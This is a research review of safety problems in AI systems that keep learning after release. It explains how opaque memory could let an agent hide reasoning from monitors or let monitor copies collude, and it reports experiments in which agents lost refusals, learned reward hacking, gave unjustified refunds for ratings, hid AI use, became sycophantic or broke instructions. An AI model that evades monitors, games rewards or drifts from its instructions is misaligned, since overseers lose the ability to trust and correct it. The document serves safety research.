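
Developers can remove documents about, say, biological weapons from a model's training data. A static model can still read such documents after release if it has access to them, so filtering depends on the limit to how much the model can absorb and combine within one context window.

Storage-based learning relaxes the limit because an agent can collect and organize material in its notes over many sessions. But the knowledge is still missing from the weights. If the notes are legible, a filter can check them, and deleting the dangerous ones restores most of the original protection.

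Weight-based learning is a more serious problem. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's service today, the developer can scan the whole dataset before training starts. An attacker could give a learning system the same material one harmless-looking piece at a time. Subramani and colleagues report that a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues found filtering pretraining data to be the strongest available defence against malicious fine-tuning, but doubt that this would carry over to continual learners.

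Filtering also hides information about safety measures, such as how a monitoring system works, but a continual learner might come across this information after deployment. Filtering could still influence a model's dispositions early in training. Developers could also add a second filter that blocks updates from dangerous material, but they would have to build it specifically for learning systems.

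### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers look inside a network for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, and circuits, which are connected parts that carry out a computation.

When a system learns by storing notes, its network doesn't change, so a correct map of the network's circuits remains correct. But the notes may produce patterns of activity that the researchers didn't see when they made the map. These new patterns could make a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity) less accurate.

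When a model learns by updating its weights, what researchers know about its features can go out of date. Barez proposes "differential interpretability", methods that check whether a known safety feature is still intact after recent updates. If researchers had found 50 features that produce refusals, they could check those 50 after every batch of updates instead of trying millions of prompts. They might also see a mechanism weaken before the model's behaviour changed. Barez says mature tools for this don't exist yet.

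Chan cites research suggesting that fine-tuning often adds a shallow "wrapper" around existing circuits and leaves those circuits in place. Old circuit maps would then stay accurate for longer, but they could mislead researchers about the model's behavior. If a wrapper stopped the refusal circuit from affecting the output, researchers who checked only that circuit would find it intact even while the model complied with dangerous requests. They would also need to check the connections around it.

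Activation probes are promising because, Chan reports, they perform about as well as classifiers built from language models and use a fraction of the compute. The lower compute requirement would make frequent checks and recalibration practical. Nobody had applied probes to continual learning when Chan gave the talk, and they aren't sufficient on their own even for static models.

### Reading a model's reasoning

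Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use a second model to scan these steps for signs of bad intentions. This works partly because a language model can do only limited sequential computation before it produces the next token, so long reasoning generally has to pass through text that the second model can read.

Text-based memory preserves this advantage and also lets monitors read what the agent has chosen to remember. An opaque memory could remove it. If an agent can read and write long lists of numbers without producing any text, it can continue its reasoning there, and a monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss it. Both are forms of storage-based learning, so whether the memory is legible matters more here than whether the weights are fixed.

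Weight updates cause a different problem, because developers calibrate a monitor on the version of the system they release. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that, as the system changes, the monitor may raise alarms about inputs the system has learned to handle well, or miss new kinds of failure. If the system is also trained on the monitor's scores, it will learn to avoid detection.

Developers sometimes plan to use one copy of an untrusted model to monitor another. A shared opaque memory would let the two copies coordinate in secret. Denying the monitor access to the memory would prevent that, but the monitor would then lack information available to the copy it supervises.

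Some control methods could still work with modest changes. One is resampling, in which a monitor rejects a suspicious output and the model tries again. Subramani and colleagues suggest that the system should learn from an output only after the monitor has approved it. They don't expect this to make the system much less capable.

| Method | What it assumes | Storage-based learning | Weight-based learning | What still holds |
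|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and character training | Trained dispositions last | Dispositions remain, but notes can change how the system acts | Later updates can weaken them | Training methods, if cheap enough to repeat |
| Pre-release testing | Users get the system that evaluators tested | Results may not hold once the memory fills up | Results age with every update | Tests of snapshots; consistency checks |
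| Filtering of pretraining data | The system can't learn much of the missing material later | Dangerous knowledge can build up in notes | Dangerous knowledge can enter the weights | Early influence on dispositions; filters on notes |
| Interpretability | The network stays the same | Maps stay correct, but probes may become less accurate | Maps can become wrong or misleading | Methods for finding features; cheap probes |
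| Reading a model's reasoning | Long reasoning appears as text, and the monitor fits the model | Text notes help; opaque memory can hide reasoning | The monitor may no longer fit the model | Monitoring, if developers recalibrate it and keep it separate |

### The case for transfer

The case for continuing to work on static models is strong because every snapshot of a learning system is a static model. Anything that helps evaluators understand static models therefore also helps them understand snapshots. An evaluator who can't tell whether a fixed model is deceptive is unlikely to be able to tell with one that changes, so better tests, probes and monitors are needed whether or not models keep learning.

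General-purpose assistants already use storage-based learning, which doesn't change the weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) pairs a fixed model with an external memory, partly because each weight update would require a new round of evaluation and safety checks. The memory stores lessons from ordinary feedback, such as whether a customer accepted a proposed solution. If most continual learning takes this form, findings about a model's weights will still hold as the system learns. But the stored lessons can change its behaviour, so developers would still need some safety checks.

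There is also a strategic argument for studying current designs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that the current approach to building frontier AI will remain dominant for the foreseeable future, including in the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks). The assumption is partly pragmatic, because the company wants an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures it could put in place at any point. If very capable systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble existing ones, and research aimed at a later design won't be ready or relevant.

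Google DeepMind considers two ways this assumption could fail. Progress under the current approach could stall, or a new approach could replace it. But continual learning could be adopted without either happening. The company expects learning and search to be central to future systems, and a language model that kept training after release would fit that description. So the assumption is a good reason to study language models, but a weaker reason to expect their weights to stay fixed.

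Some of the research in the plan would transfer to learning systems anyway. The plan calls for an accurate way to judge whether an AI's action is good or bad. Developers could use the same judgments to decide which experiences a continual learner should learn from.

The strongest evidence for more work on static models is that nobody can yet give firm assurances about them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment in its models is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, the training processes Anthropic used, and direct assessments of the models' alignment. The limitations it lists include that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be hard to find.

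METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. METR expects different terms in future. Outside checks of a developer's safety argument can therefore be quite limited even for models that don't change.

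OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also notes that a simulated environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in normal use. Tests are still informative, since models that did better in one of OpenAI's evaluations also tended to do better in production.

Anthropic's report supports both sides of the debate. The limitations it lists show that much basic work remains on static models, and any test of a snapshot would rely on that work. But its argument's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and this could become false between reports if a system gains capabilities after release. The argument also relies on what Anthropic knows about how it trained its models, and a continual learner keeps training after release.

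### 1,750 snapshots a year

The snapshot argument assumes that evaluators can test enough snapshots in time. A system that updates every five hours, as Composer does, produces 1,752 snapshots a year.

If a thorough safety test takes two weeks, or 336 hours, a system that updates every five hours will update 336 / 5 ≈ 67 times during the test. The results are accurate for the snapshot tested, but by the end users have a version 67 updates newer. One team running such tests continuously could complete 26 a year, covering about 1.5% of the snapshots. Covering all of them would take about 67 teams working at the same time.

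With enough teams, the developer could delay releasing each snapshot until its test was complete. Users would always have a tested model, two weeks behind the newest one. But user feedback would then come from a version 67 updates older than the one in training, and Cursor keeps its cycle short to avoid such a gap.

Separate copies greatly increase the number of snapshots. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which produces about 263 million snapshots a year.

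The five-hour interval comes from a real product, but the two-week test is only an illustration. Automated tests can run in parallel and finish within hours, as Cursor's do. Testing that needs human experts or follows an agent through tasks lasting several days is much harder to speed up.

### When bounds or sampling would be enough

An old test result can still be useful if the system hasn't changed much. Let z₀ be the state of the system that evaluators tested and z₁ its current state. For an input x, let D be the largest difference between the two states in the probability of any set of responses. Then, for any harmful kind of response H,

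p(H | z₁, x) ≤ p(H | z₀, x) + D.

If the tested system gives a harmful response 0.1% of the time and D is at most 0.5%, the current system does so at most 0.6% of the time. That bound may be acceptable for rude replies, but it is too loose for a catastrophic action that must happen less than once in a million attempts, because 0.6% is 6,000 times that rate.

Small updates also add up. If each one can change the probability by at most 0.01 percentage points, 67 updates can change it by 0.67 points and a year's worth by about 17.5. A useful limit therefore has to apply to the total distance from the tested version, as in Barez's proposal for automatic retesting. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest another safeguard, stopping a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where evaluators can reliably predict its behaviour.

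The hard part is guaranteeing a small D on inputs that nobody has tried. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) instead limits how far the weights can move. It addresses the problem that benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact file of weights. The file compresses each weight to four bits, so each stored value covers a small range of possible weights. The method lets the model learn within those ranges, and a proof shows that training can't move a weight out of its range, so the released file never changes.

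This bounds the model's weights but not its behaviour. The method is useful only if the model behaves differently after learning, so approval of the original model doesn't automatically cover what it has learned since. Evaluators would still have to measure how much harmful behaviour could arise within the permitted ranges.

Evaluators who can't test every snapshot can test a random sample. If a fraction f of the snapshots is unsafe and a test always recognizes an unsafe one, the chance of finding at least one in n tests is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 26 tests a year, evaluators would have a 94% chance of finding a problem that affected 10% of snapshots, but only a 23% chance if it affected 1%. With 300 faster tests, the chance of finding the rarer problem would rise to 95%.

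Sampling works well for common problems and for slow drift, where neighbouring snapshots resemble each other, but badly for rare or sudden changes and for systems that behave better when they recognize a test. It can detect a problem only after people have used the unsafe version, so it works best when the harm is reversible and the developer can quickly restore an earlier snapshot.

A developer could avoid the timing problem for its customers by keeping the continual learner inside the company and releasing only snapshots that have passed full tests. Subramani and colleagues consider this plausible but are unsure how likely it is. Customers would receive static models, and the usual tests would apply to them. Employees would still work with the untested learner, however, and Anthropic already considers catastrophic harm more likely from internal use of its models than from external use.

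## What have experiments on today's systems shown?

Several experiments have found that AI systems refuse fewer harmful requests after learning through stored notes, self-training or ordinary fine-tuning, even when the material they learn from looks harmless. Simple repairs usually undo only part of the damage. Most of the experiments used a substitute for learning in deployment, such as simulated users or a single round of fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have tested the daily character training suggested in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*.

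### Notes from harmless work

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested SE-Agent, which fixes software bugs and learns by storing notes. It summarizes its attempts as general strategies and reads them before later tasks. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model whose weights stayed fixed. After three rounds on a standard set of bugs, the researchers asked the agent to write harmful programs, once with an empty memory and once with its strategies in the context window.

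The agent refused 99.4% of the requests with an empty memory, but only 54.4% with its strategies. The share of requests on which it did what an attacker would want (the attack success rate) rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The strategies came from fixing bugs, so the agent had no obvious reason to become more compliant.

This was real storage-based learning, because the agent wrote notes about its own work, though it worked on a benchmark and not for customers. The comparison has a weakness, because the agent without notes also had less text in its context window. The drop in refusals might therefore come from the lessons in the notes or from reading a lot of text about completing coding tasks. Testing the agent with irrelevant notes of the same length would have helped to separate the two explanations.

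### Learning the wrong lesson from success

A record of past successes can also mislead an agent. Shao and colleagues tested seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 40 cases they wrote about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of earlier actions, the feedback on those actions, and a new request.

On average, the models gave an unsafe response 71.8% of the time, usually by repeating what had earned good feedback before. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Without the history in memory, none of the models gave an unsafe response. This is a strong control because only the memory differed.

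But these agents hadn't learned anything in deployment, because the researchers wrote the histories by hand. The result shows that models will follow a misleading memory, but not how often ordinary work would produce one.

In a smaller experiment, the memory built up on its own as an agent using Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service. The researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

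The experiment used storage-based learning and simulated customers. Its unsafe rate is a coarse measurement because it comes from ten requests, each of which moves the rate by ten percentage points. Still, an evaluator who checked the agent at round 50 would have approved a system that became unsafe within the next ten rounds, with no change to its weights.

### Self-training and better workflows

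The same researchers found that safety declined more gradually when training changed a model's weights. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains itself by solving them. The researchers ran it for 200 steps on two versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, testing the models on harmful requests every ten steps. Safety declined even though the data the models generated contained nothing explicitly harmful.

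One of these was a base model, which had probably had little safety training to lose. A more worrying case was SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks it recently failed. The underlying model had refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but after this training it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites.

In both cases, the weights changed during automated training, before anyone used the system. This training is still a closer substitute for deployment than fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, because the system learns from experience it generates itself.

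An agent can also become less safe without any change to its weights or notes. AFlow is a program that searches for better ways to arrange an agent's steps. Over 20 iterations on coding problems, it settled on a workflow that made three attempts at each task and combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to select detailed answers, so it selected working malicious code over a harmless imitation. This optimization also happened before deployment, but a deployed agent that reorganized its own work could run into the same problem.

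Shao and colleagues also report that agents often created insecure tools and reused them. In 25 pairs of tasks, the average unsafe rate across eight models was 65.5%. In a separate test, they hid malicious code in eight popular software projects to make 371 samples. The best model refused to turn these samples into tools only 7.28% of the time. These figures are less informative about learning because they don't compare an agent before and after it gained experience. A static model can also miss malicious code, but a learning agent makes the problem worse by keeping the tool.

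### Drift within a long session

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied whether coding agents keep following an instruction during a long session. The researchers used the system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, to tell the agent to favour one value over another, such as efficiency over security. The agent then completed 12 programming tasks. In half of the conditions, the code contained comments in favour of the opposite value. Some were written as friendly tips from a colleague, and others as warnings of legal trouble.

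The experiment covered three pairs of values: efficiency versus security, convenience versus security, and usefulness of data versus privacy. For each pair, the researchers ran four conditions, with the instruction favouring either value and the comments present or absent. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 ten times in each condition, for 360 runs in total. They also shuffled the tasks so that harder ones didn't always come last.

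The clearest result came from GPT-5 mini. Its instructions were to save time by relying on an earlier login check, while the comments favoured checking again. By the ninth task, it broke the instruction in every run. A second model, used to detect deliberate violations, showed the same rise, from 0% at the start to 100%. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency, GPT-5 mini drifted much less.

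Most of this drift was therefore towards security and privacy. The agents failed to follow instructions, but they did not lose those values. This could still be dangerous, because someone with access to the code could invent a security concern to make an agent ignore a legitimate order. Grok Code Fast 1 also drifted away from privacy, which is more worrying. Despite an instruction to protect privacy, it sometimes exported personal data without anonymizing it when comments argued that complete records were more useful.

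Violations tended to increase over a session, but so did the number of persuasive comments the agents had read. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of a long context from that of repeated persuasion. Violations also rose in some runs without comments, but the second model didn't classify those violations as deliberate, so they may have been mistakes.

None of these agents learned in a lasting way, because everything happened within one context window. The results are most relevant to an assistant whose sessions last for weeks or one that saves its conclusions as notes.

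Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, gives much more dramatic figures for groups of agents working together, but they are projections from 847 simulated workflows. Rath modelled how agents built on GPT-4 and Claude might behave over 3 to 18 months. In the simulation, task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, and detectable drift begins after a median of 73 interactions. These results can't show that real agents drift at this rate. The paper's small p-values mean only that the differences are unlikely to be chance variation within the simulation.

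The same caution applies to Rath's more encouraging figures. In the simulation, agents with long-term memory were more stable, which seems to conflict with what happened to SE-Agent, but a simulated result is weak evidence against a measured one. Rath's list of 12 things to monitor, including changes in tool use and how often people have to intervene, may be more useful than the figures.

### Updating weights from users' replies

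Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system that updates a model's weights while people are using it. It serves a personal agent that works on the user's computer, and it learns from whatever happens after each response:

1. A judge model reads the user's next message and votes on whether the agent's response was good, bad or unclear. The majority vote becomes a reward of +1, −1 or 0.
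2. If the message contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first," the judge turns it into a short hint.
3. The system shows the hint to the agent's own model and measures how it changes the probability of each token in the original response.
4. After every 16 samples, training updates the weights to increase rewarded behaviour and to bring the model's unaided responses closer to those it would give with the hint.

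Training reduces the loss L = L_reward + L_hint, which combines the two sources of information. Every scored response provides a reward, but only as a single number. Hints are rarer but contain more information about what to change.

The experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and a larger model played three users. A student wanted help with homework without appearing to have used AI, and objected to bold text, numbered lists and boxed final answers. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, defined as at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments, identified by phrases such as "well done!"

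Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn preferences that users didn't mention in their opening messages. They counted the learning as successful when the agent's first response satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. When all three users shared one model, weight updates took an average of 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.5 for Mem0, a storage-based method. When each user had a separate model, the averages were almost equal, at 15.0 and 15.1. For one user, the student, Mem0 was considerably faster, taking 13.4 sessions against 19.2. These averages, each over five trials, suggest that weight updates had an advantage mainly when users shared a model.

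The homework case shows how a learning system can adopt a questionable aim from ordinary feedback. After about a dozen sessions, the shared model left out bold text without being asked. Leaving out bold text isn't dishonest in itself, but here the purpose was to hide the use of AI. The case is an example of a bad incentive, but it isn't evidence of a broader change in values, because the experiment measured how well responses fitted users' preferences and didn't test whether the model became less honest or refused fewer requests.

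The weights changed during use, which makes this experiment one of the closest matches to weight-based learning in deployment, but the users were simulated. The system limits how strongly a hint can affect each token in an update, which makes training more stable but doesn't limit how far the model can move in total over many updates.

Cursor's Composer, by contrast, learns from real users. Jackson and colleagues argue that this makes cheating harder to hide, because a model that exploits a flaw in a simulation's reward gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work isn't done. This is plausible for broken code, which programmers notice quickly. The argument is less reassuring in the homework case, where the user is happy with the result and any harm falls on someone else.

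Repeated training on data from live users doesn't always make a model less safe. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a production chatbot from January 2024 to April 2025, eight of them after its launch. The developers tracked both rule violations and unnecessary refusals, and they report that users became more engaged while safety did not worsen. The data came from real deployment, but each version was a static model that the developers had chosen to release. The developers had about a month per version on average, compared with five hours for Composer.

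It is also unclear whether an unwanted trait grows with each round of training. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) gives a model a trait, then repeatedly trains it to prefer responses from its own previous version. In one setup, the weights carry over between rounds to imitate continual learning. The paper concludes overall that repetition usually adds little, but this conclusion also covers setups that restart each round from the original model, which are less like continual learning.

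### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside the task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none.

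In the control experiments, models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or when trained on the same insecure code after the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The broad misalignment apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, rather than on the insecure code alone.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned their model once, on data they had selected, so it didn't learn in deployment. A continual learning system might meet similar examples in its work. For example, a coding agent that gets good ratings for code with hidden flaws would be learning from data similar to the original dataset.

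Later experiments suggest that the effect depends heavily on the setup. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on programming tasks with exploitable rewards. The trained models often cheated, including on new kinds of task, and GPT-OSS wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But unlike models in earlier studies, both showed essentially no undesired behaviour on tests of their character. This training also took place before deployment, but the result is relevant to systems like Composer, which have already learned to exploit their rewards. It suggests that such cheating needn't spread into general hostility or deceit.

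Researchers also disagree about what happens inside the model. One explanation is that narrow training activates a misaligned persona that the model already has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews evidence that this depends on the fine-tuning method. In one model with 32 billion weights, removing the activity pattern associated with the persona reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random pattern had no such effect.

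But suppressing the persona during training can backfire. In another experiment that the paper reviews, steering a smaller model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, though with only one training run per condition. Rao and colleagues, whose work the paper also discusses, put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment and concluded that the evidence for both emergent misalignment and its repair is less robust than earlier papers had reported. All of these experiments used fine-tuning as a substitute for learning in deployment.

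Screening data for harmful content might not prevent unwanted changes, since the self-training data in the experiment by Shao and colleagues contained nothing explicitly harmful. Developers of continual learners should test each updated model as well as the data.

### Simple repairs recover about a quarter of the loss

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each kind of change. They told the agent to treat stored memories as references and decide independently. In the workflow step that combined answers, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety. The last column below shows the improvement divided by the original loss.

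| What the system learned from | Measure | Before | After learning | After repair | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own coding notes | Refusals of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Hand-written histories | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Search for a better workflow | Refusals of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The similar percentages may be a coincidence, but none of the repairs came close to restoring the original behaviour. The repairs were ordinary prompting methods for static models, applied to a system that has learned. After self-training, the researchers added a short round of safety training, another standard method, which raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the starting level. These quick first attempts show that an easy fix is insufficient, but a better one may still be possible.

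One such instruction worked much better. Telling agents to check outside software for malicious code before using it raised Qwen3-235B's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%. An instruction may help more when an agent has overlooked a danger than when its memories bias it towards the wrong action.

### Choosing which examples to learn from

Another approach prevents damage by leaving out some of the training data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observe that harmless examples differ in how much they weaken safety. They measure each example by the size of its gradient, Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)‖, where L is the model's error on input xᵢ with target answer yᵢ and θ is the model's weights. A large gradient means that training on the example would change the weights a lot.

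Examples with large gradients did the most harm. Many were questions with very short answers, which clash with the longer responses an aligned model tends to give. Training on them seems to pull the model back towards its behaviour before alignment training. The method therefore discards examples with unusually high or low error, then trains on the remaining examples whose gradients are closest to the median. By default it keeps a fifth of each batch.

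Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on four datasets in turn, covering general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the stages of training and three repetitions. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and O-LoRA stores each task's weight changes in a separate set of directions.

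| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Selection by gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Random selection is a useful control because training on less data could reduce the damage by itself. Random selection helped a little, but choosing examples by gradient helped much more. The advantage over O-LoRA is less certain, especially on Qwen3-4B, where the results varied widely and the averages were nearly the same. Task performance was about as good as with ordinary fine-tuning, or better. The main drawback was 51% more computation.

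Bach and colleagues propose a new rule for selecting data, but they apply it to ordinary fine-tuning, with four fixed public datasets as a substitute for deployment. The rule might be harder to use on a system that learns from its users, because an unexpected correction may produce a large gradient when the model has something important to learn. Titans, Google's memory design, uses large gradients to identify text worth storing. A developer might therefore have to choose between letting a model learn quickly and protecting its safety training.

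It may also be possible to restore safety after fine-tuning. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) identifies the weights most closely related to alignment and repairs them. This fully restored alignment on Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B. Restoring it was harder on two Llama 2 models, which had given no harmful responses before fine-tuning. The method repairs a static model after one-off fine-tuning, and the results don't show whether it would keep working after hundreds of updates.

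### Repeated alignment training

The most obvious remedy for drift is to keep doing alignment training. Chen and colleagues describe the general aim as satisfying current preferences while preserving behaviour that developers have already approved. In simplified form, training would minimize

L_current + λR,

where L_current is the loss on current preferences, R measures how far the model has moved from its earlier aligned behaviour, and λ controls how much that movement matters. Choosing a good R is difficult. Bach and colleagues tried penalizing changes in the model's probabilities relative to the aligned version, and this barely helped. On Qwen2.5, the attack success rate fell only from 36.7% to 33.5%, and on Qwen3 it rose slightly.

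In Cursor's work, Jackson and colleagues repeatedly train Composer to be a better programmer. They didn't test repeated character training, so their results don't show whether it would keep a model's values stable. The proposal in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* borrows only the idea of frequent updates from this work.

In the nearest experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI mixed a small amount of data about beneficial traits into a larger run of reinforcement learning. The examples came from areas such as health, law and engineering and put those traits under pressure. OpenAI reports that the model became more truthful, transparent and open to correction, and improved on dozens of other tests, including ones for deception and reward hacking. The result supports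 including character training in every update, but the experiment used ordinary training before release and didn't test what happens over many updates.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reviews studies that disagree about whether the effects of alignment training survive later training. OpenAI's trained model resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a comparison model that used the same amount of computation, and the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later reinforcement learning. In other studies, later training for capabilities removed some alignment effects, and a small fraction of conflicting data erased them. Teaching a model that reward hacking is acceptable also did not prevent broader misalignment once the model learned to hack.

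*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that a model which has been misaligned and then repaired could become misaligned again after a few steps of malicious fine-tuning. The paper reports that models learn faster when they return to a kind of data they have seen before. In one test, a model trained on film reviews with one sentiment learned that sentiment more quickly the second time, and longer initial training strengthened the effect. If continual learners behave the same way, preventing a bad update would be better than correcting it later, and restoring an earlier snapshot might be safer than retraining.

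Automatic repairs could also reduce one problem while worsening another. Consistency training uses a model's own responses to create new training examples, which would make it easy to repeat. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) made models misbehave through fine-tuning, then applied several versions of this method. Two of them reduced emergent misalignment in about three-quarters of runs. But every version increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, more often than it reduced it. A developer who checked only for emergent misalignment could approve a daily repair that was steadily making the model more sycophantic. This experiment, too, applied a method designed for static models only once, after one-off fine-tuning.

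### Which results recur, and what that means for tractability

The best-supported finding is that learning from harmless-looking material can weaken refusals. This happened when SE-Agent wrote notes, when models trained themselves, when AFlow rearranged an agent's steps, and when Bach and colleagues fine-tuned models on public datasets. These designs change different parts of a system, so the finding probably doesn't depend on any one of them. *CharacterFlywheel* suggests that developers can avoid the decline when they have time to test each version.

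Feedback has also repeatedly rewarded the wrong behavior. Composer learned to make invalid tool calls, the customer service agent learned to give refunds, and the homework assistant learned to hide signs of AI use. Several attempts to repair such problems partly worked, though how well depended on the model and the method.

Other findings rest on narrower evidence. The sudden collapse at round 60 appeared in one simulated scenario, and the stronger drift towards security and privacy appeared in one experimental framework. Emergent misalignment has appeared in several studies, but changes in the training method can reduce it, reverse the effect of a repair or prevent it from appearing. A researcher who wants results that apply to many future designs should probably start with the loss of refusals.

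Researchers can study a problem that appears in several continual learning designs without predicting which design will be adopted. This makes the subject more tractable than it might seem from *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, which raises the concern that continual learning may be too hard to predict for researchers to find good ways to influence it. Many of these experiments used models with only 4 to 8 billion weights and found large effects within a few rounds or a few hundred training steps.

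One important experiment still has not been done. A researcher could take a system like the one Wang and colleagues built, let it learn from simulated users over hundreds of updates, and test its refusals and honesty after each one. One copy would get a little character training with every update, a second would get the same amount of unrelated training, and a third would get neither. The components already exist, and a small team could plausibly finish it within a year.

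## Are today's testbeds realistic enough?

Today's testbeds are realistic enough to show that certain failures can happen and to try out ways of measuring them, but too artificial to predict how often those failures would occur in a widely used product. They are most realistic for storage-based learning, because researchers can already run frontier models that keep notes. They are weakest at reproducing months of connected work with many real users.

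The objection to starting now is that researchers without a capable learning system have to test a weak substitute, whose failures may not resemble the real ones. Alex Mallen raises this concern in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research about values that spread between instances through long-term memory. Researchers often study such a danger by building a "model organism", a system they deliberately give the problem. Mallen warns that today's model organisms may be misleading, either because developers will implement memory very differently or because current models use memory too poorly. He therefore expects research on countermeasures to be more productive later.

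The first of these reasons still holds, but the second has weakened, because in Epoch AI's board-game tests, frontier models got much better at using notes between July and October 2026.

A poor testbed can overstate or understate the risk. A small model may break a rule because it lost track of the rule among its notes, a mistake a better model might not make. But a capable model could hide instructions to later instances in a shared memory, which a small model may be unable to do on purpose.

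### Five parts of realism

A testbed can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another, so it helps to consider the parts separately.

| Part | What a widely used learning system might have | Closest match today | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update rule | Notes, weight updates or both | Claude Code's notes; the weight updates in Wang and colleagues' experiment | Opaque memory shared by many instances |
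| Length of experience | Months of connected work | Tens of problems or about 100 simulated rounds | Lessons that build on much earlier lessons |
| Source of feedback | Real people and real consequences | Simulated users; real users in Cursor's Composer | Outsiders can't run experiments on Composer's users |
| Capability of the model | Frontier | Frontier models with notes | Most weight-update experiments use small models |
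| Number of users | Thousands or millions | Three simulated users sharing one model | Interactions among many users' lessons |

No experiment available to outside researchers matches all five. They can combine a realistic update rule with a frontier model when studying storage-based learning, but for weight-based learning they usually have to use a less capable model, because the leading developers don't publish the weights of their strongest ones. Realistic tasks help only partly. Asawa and colleagues had experts validate each of the six areas in CL-Bench, but an agent's experience in the benchmark is still short.

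How realistic a testbed must be depends on the claim. One convincing case is enough to show that learning from harmless work can weaken refusals, but estimating how often this would happen to customers requires realistic customers. Mallen accepts that some questions of method may be worth settling now, such as how to build a model that is mostly aligned but occasionally schemes, and how to test countermeasures on it.

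### Testing a trajectory

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a way of using today's systems to prepare for later ones. They describe a system by its behavioural profile, which covers what it can do and what it tends to do, much as psychologists describe people by their traits. The profile changes as the system learns, and its path over time is a trajectory. Evaluators would study trajectories as follows:

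1. They put many copies of the system in a sandbox, a controlled environment, and run each through many sessions.
2. They supply the tasks. These can follow a script, come from simulated users who react to the system, or be ones the system chooses for itself.
3. Each copy receives feedback and learns from it by whatever method the real product uses.
4. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause the learning, test each copy and record its profile.
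5. They use these records to train a monitor, a separate model that predicts a copy's later profile from its current state and the experiences it is about to have.
6. After release, the monitor forecasts how real copies will change and warns when its own predictions become unreliable.

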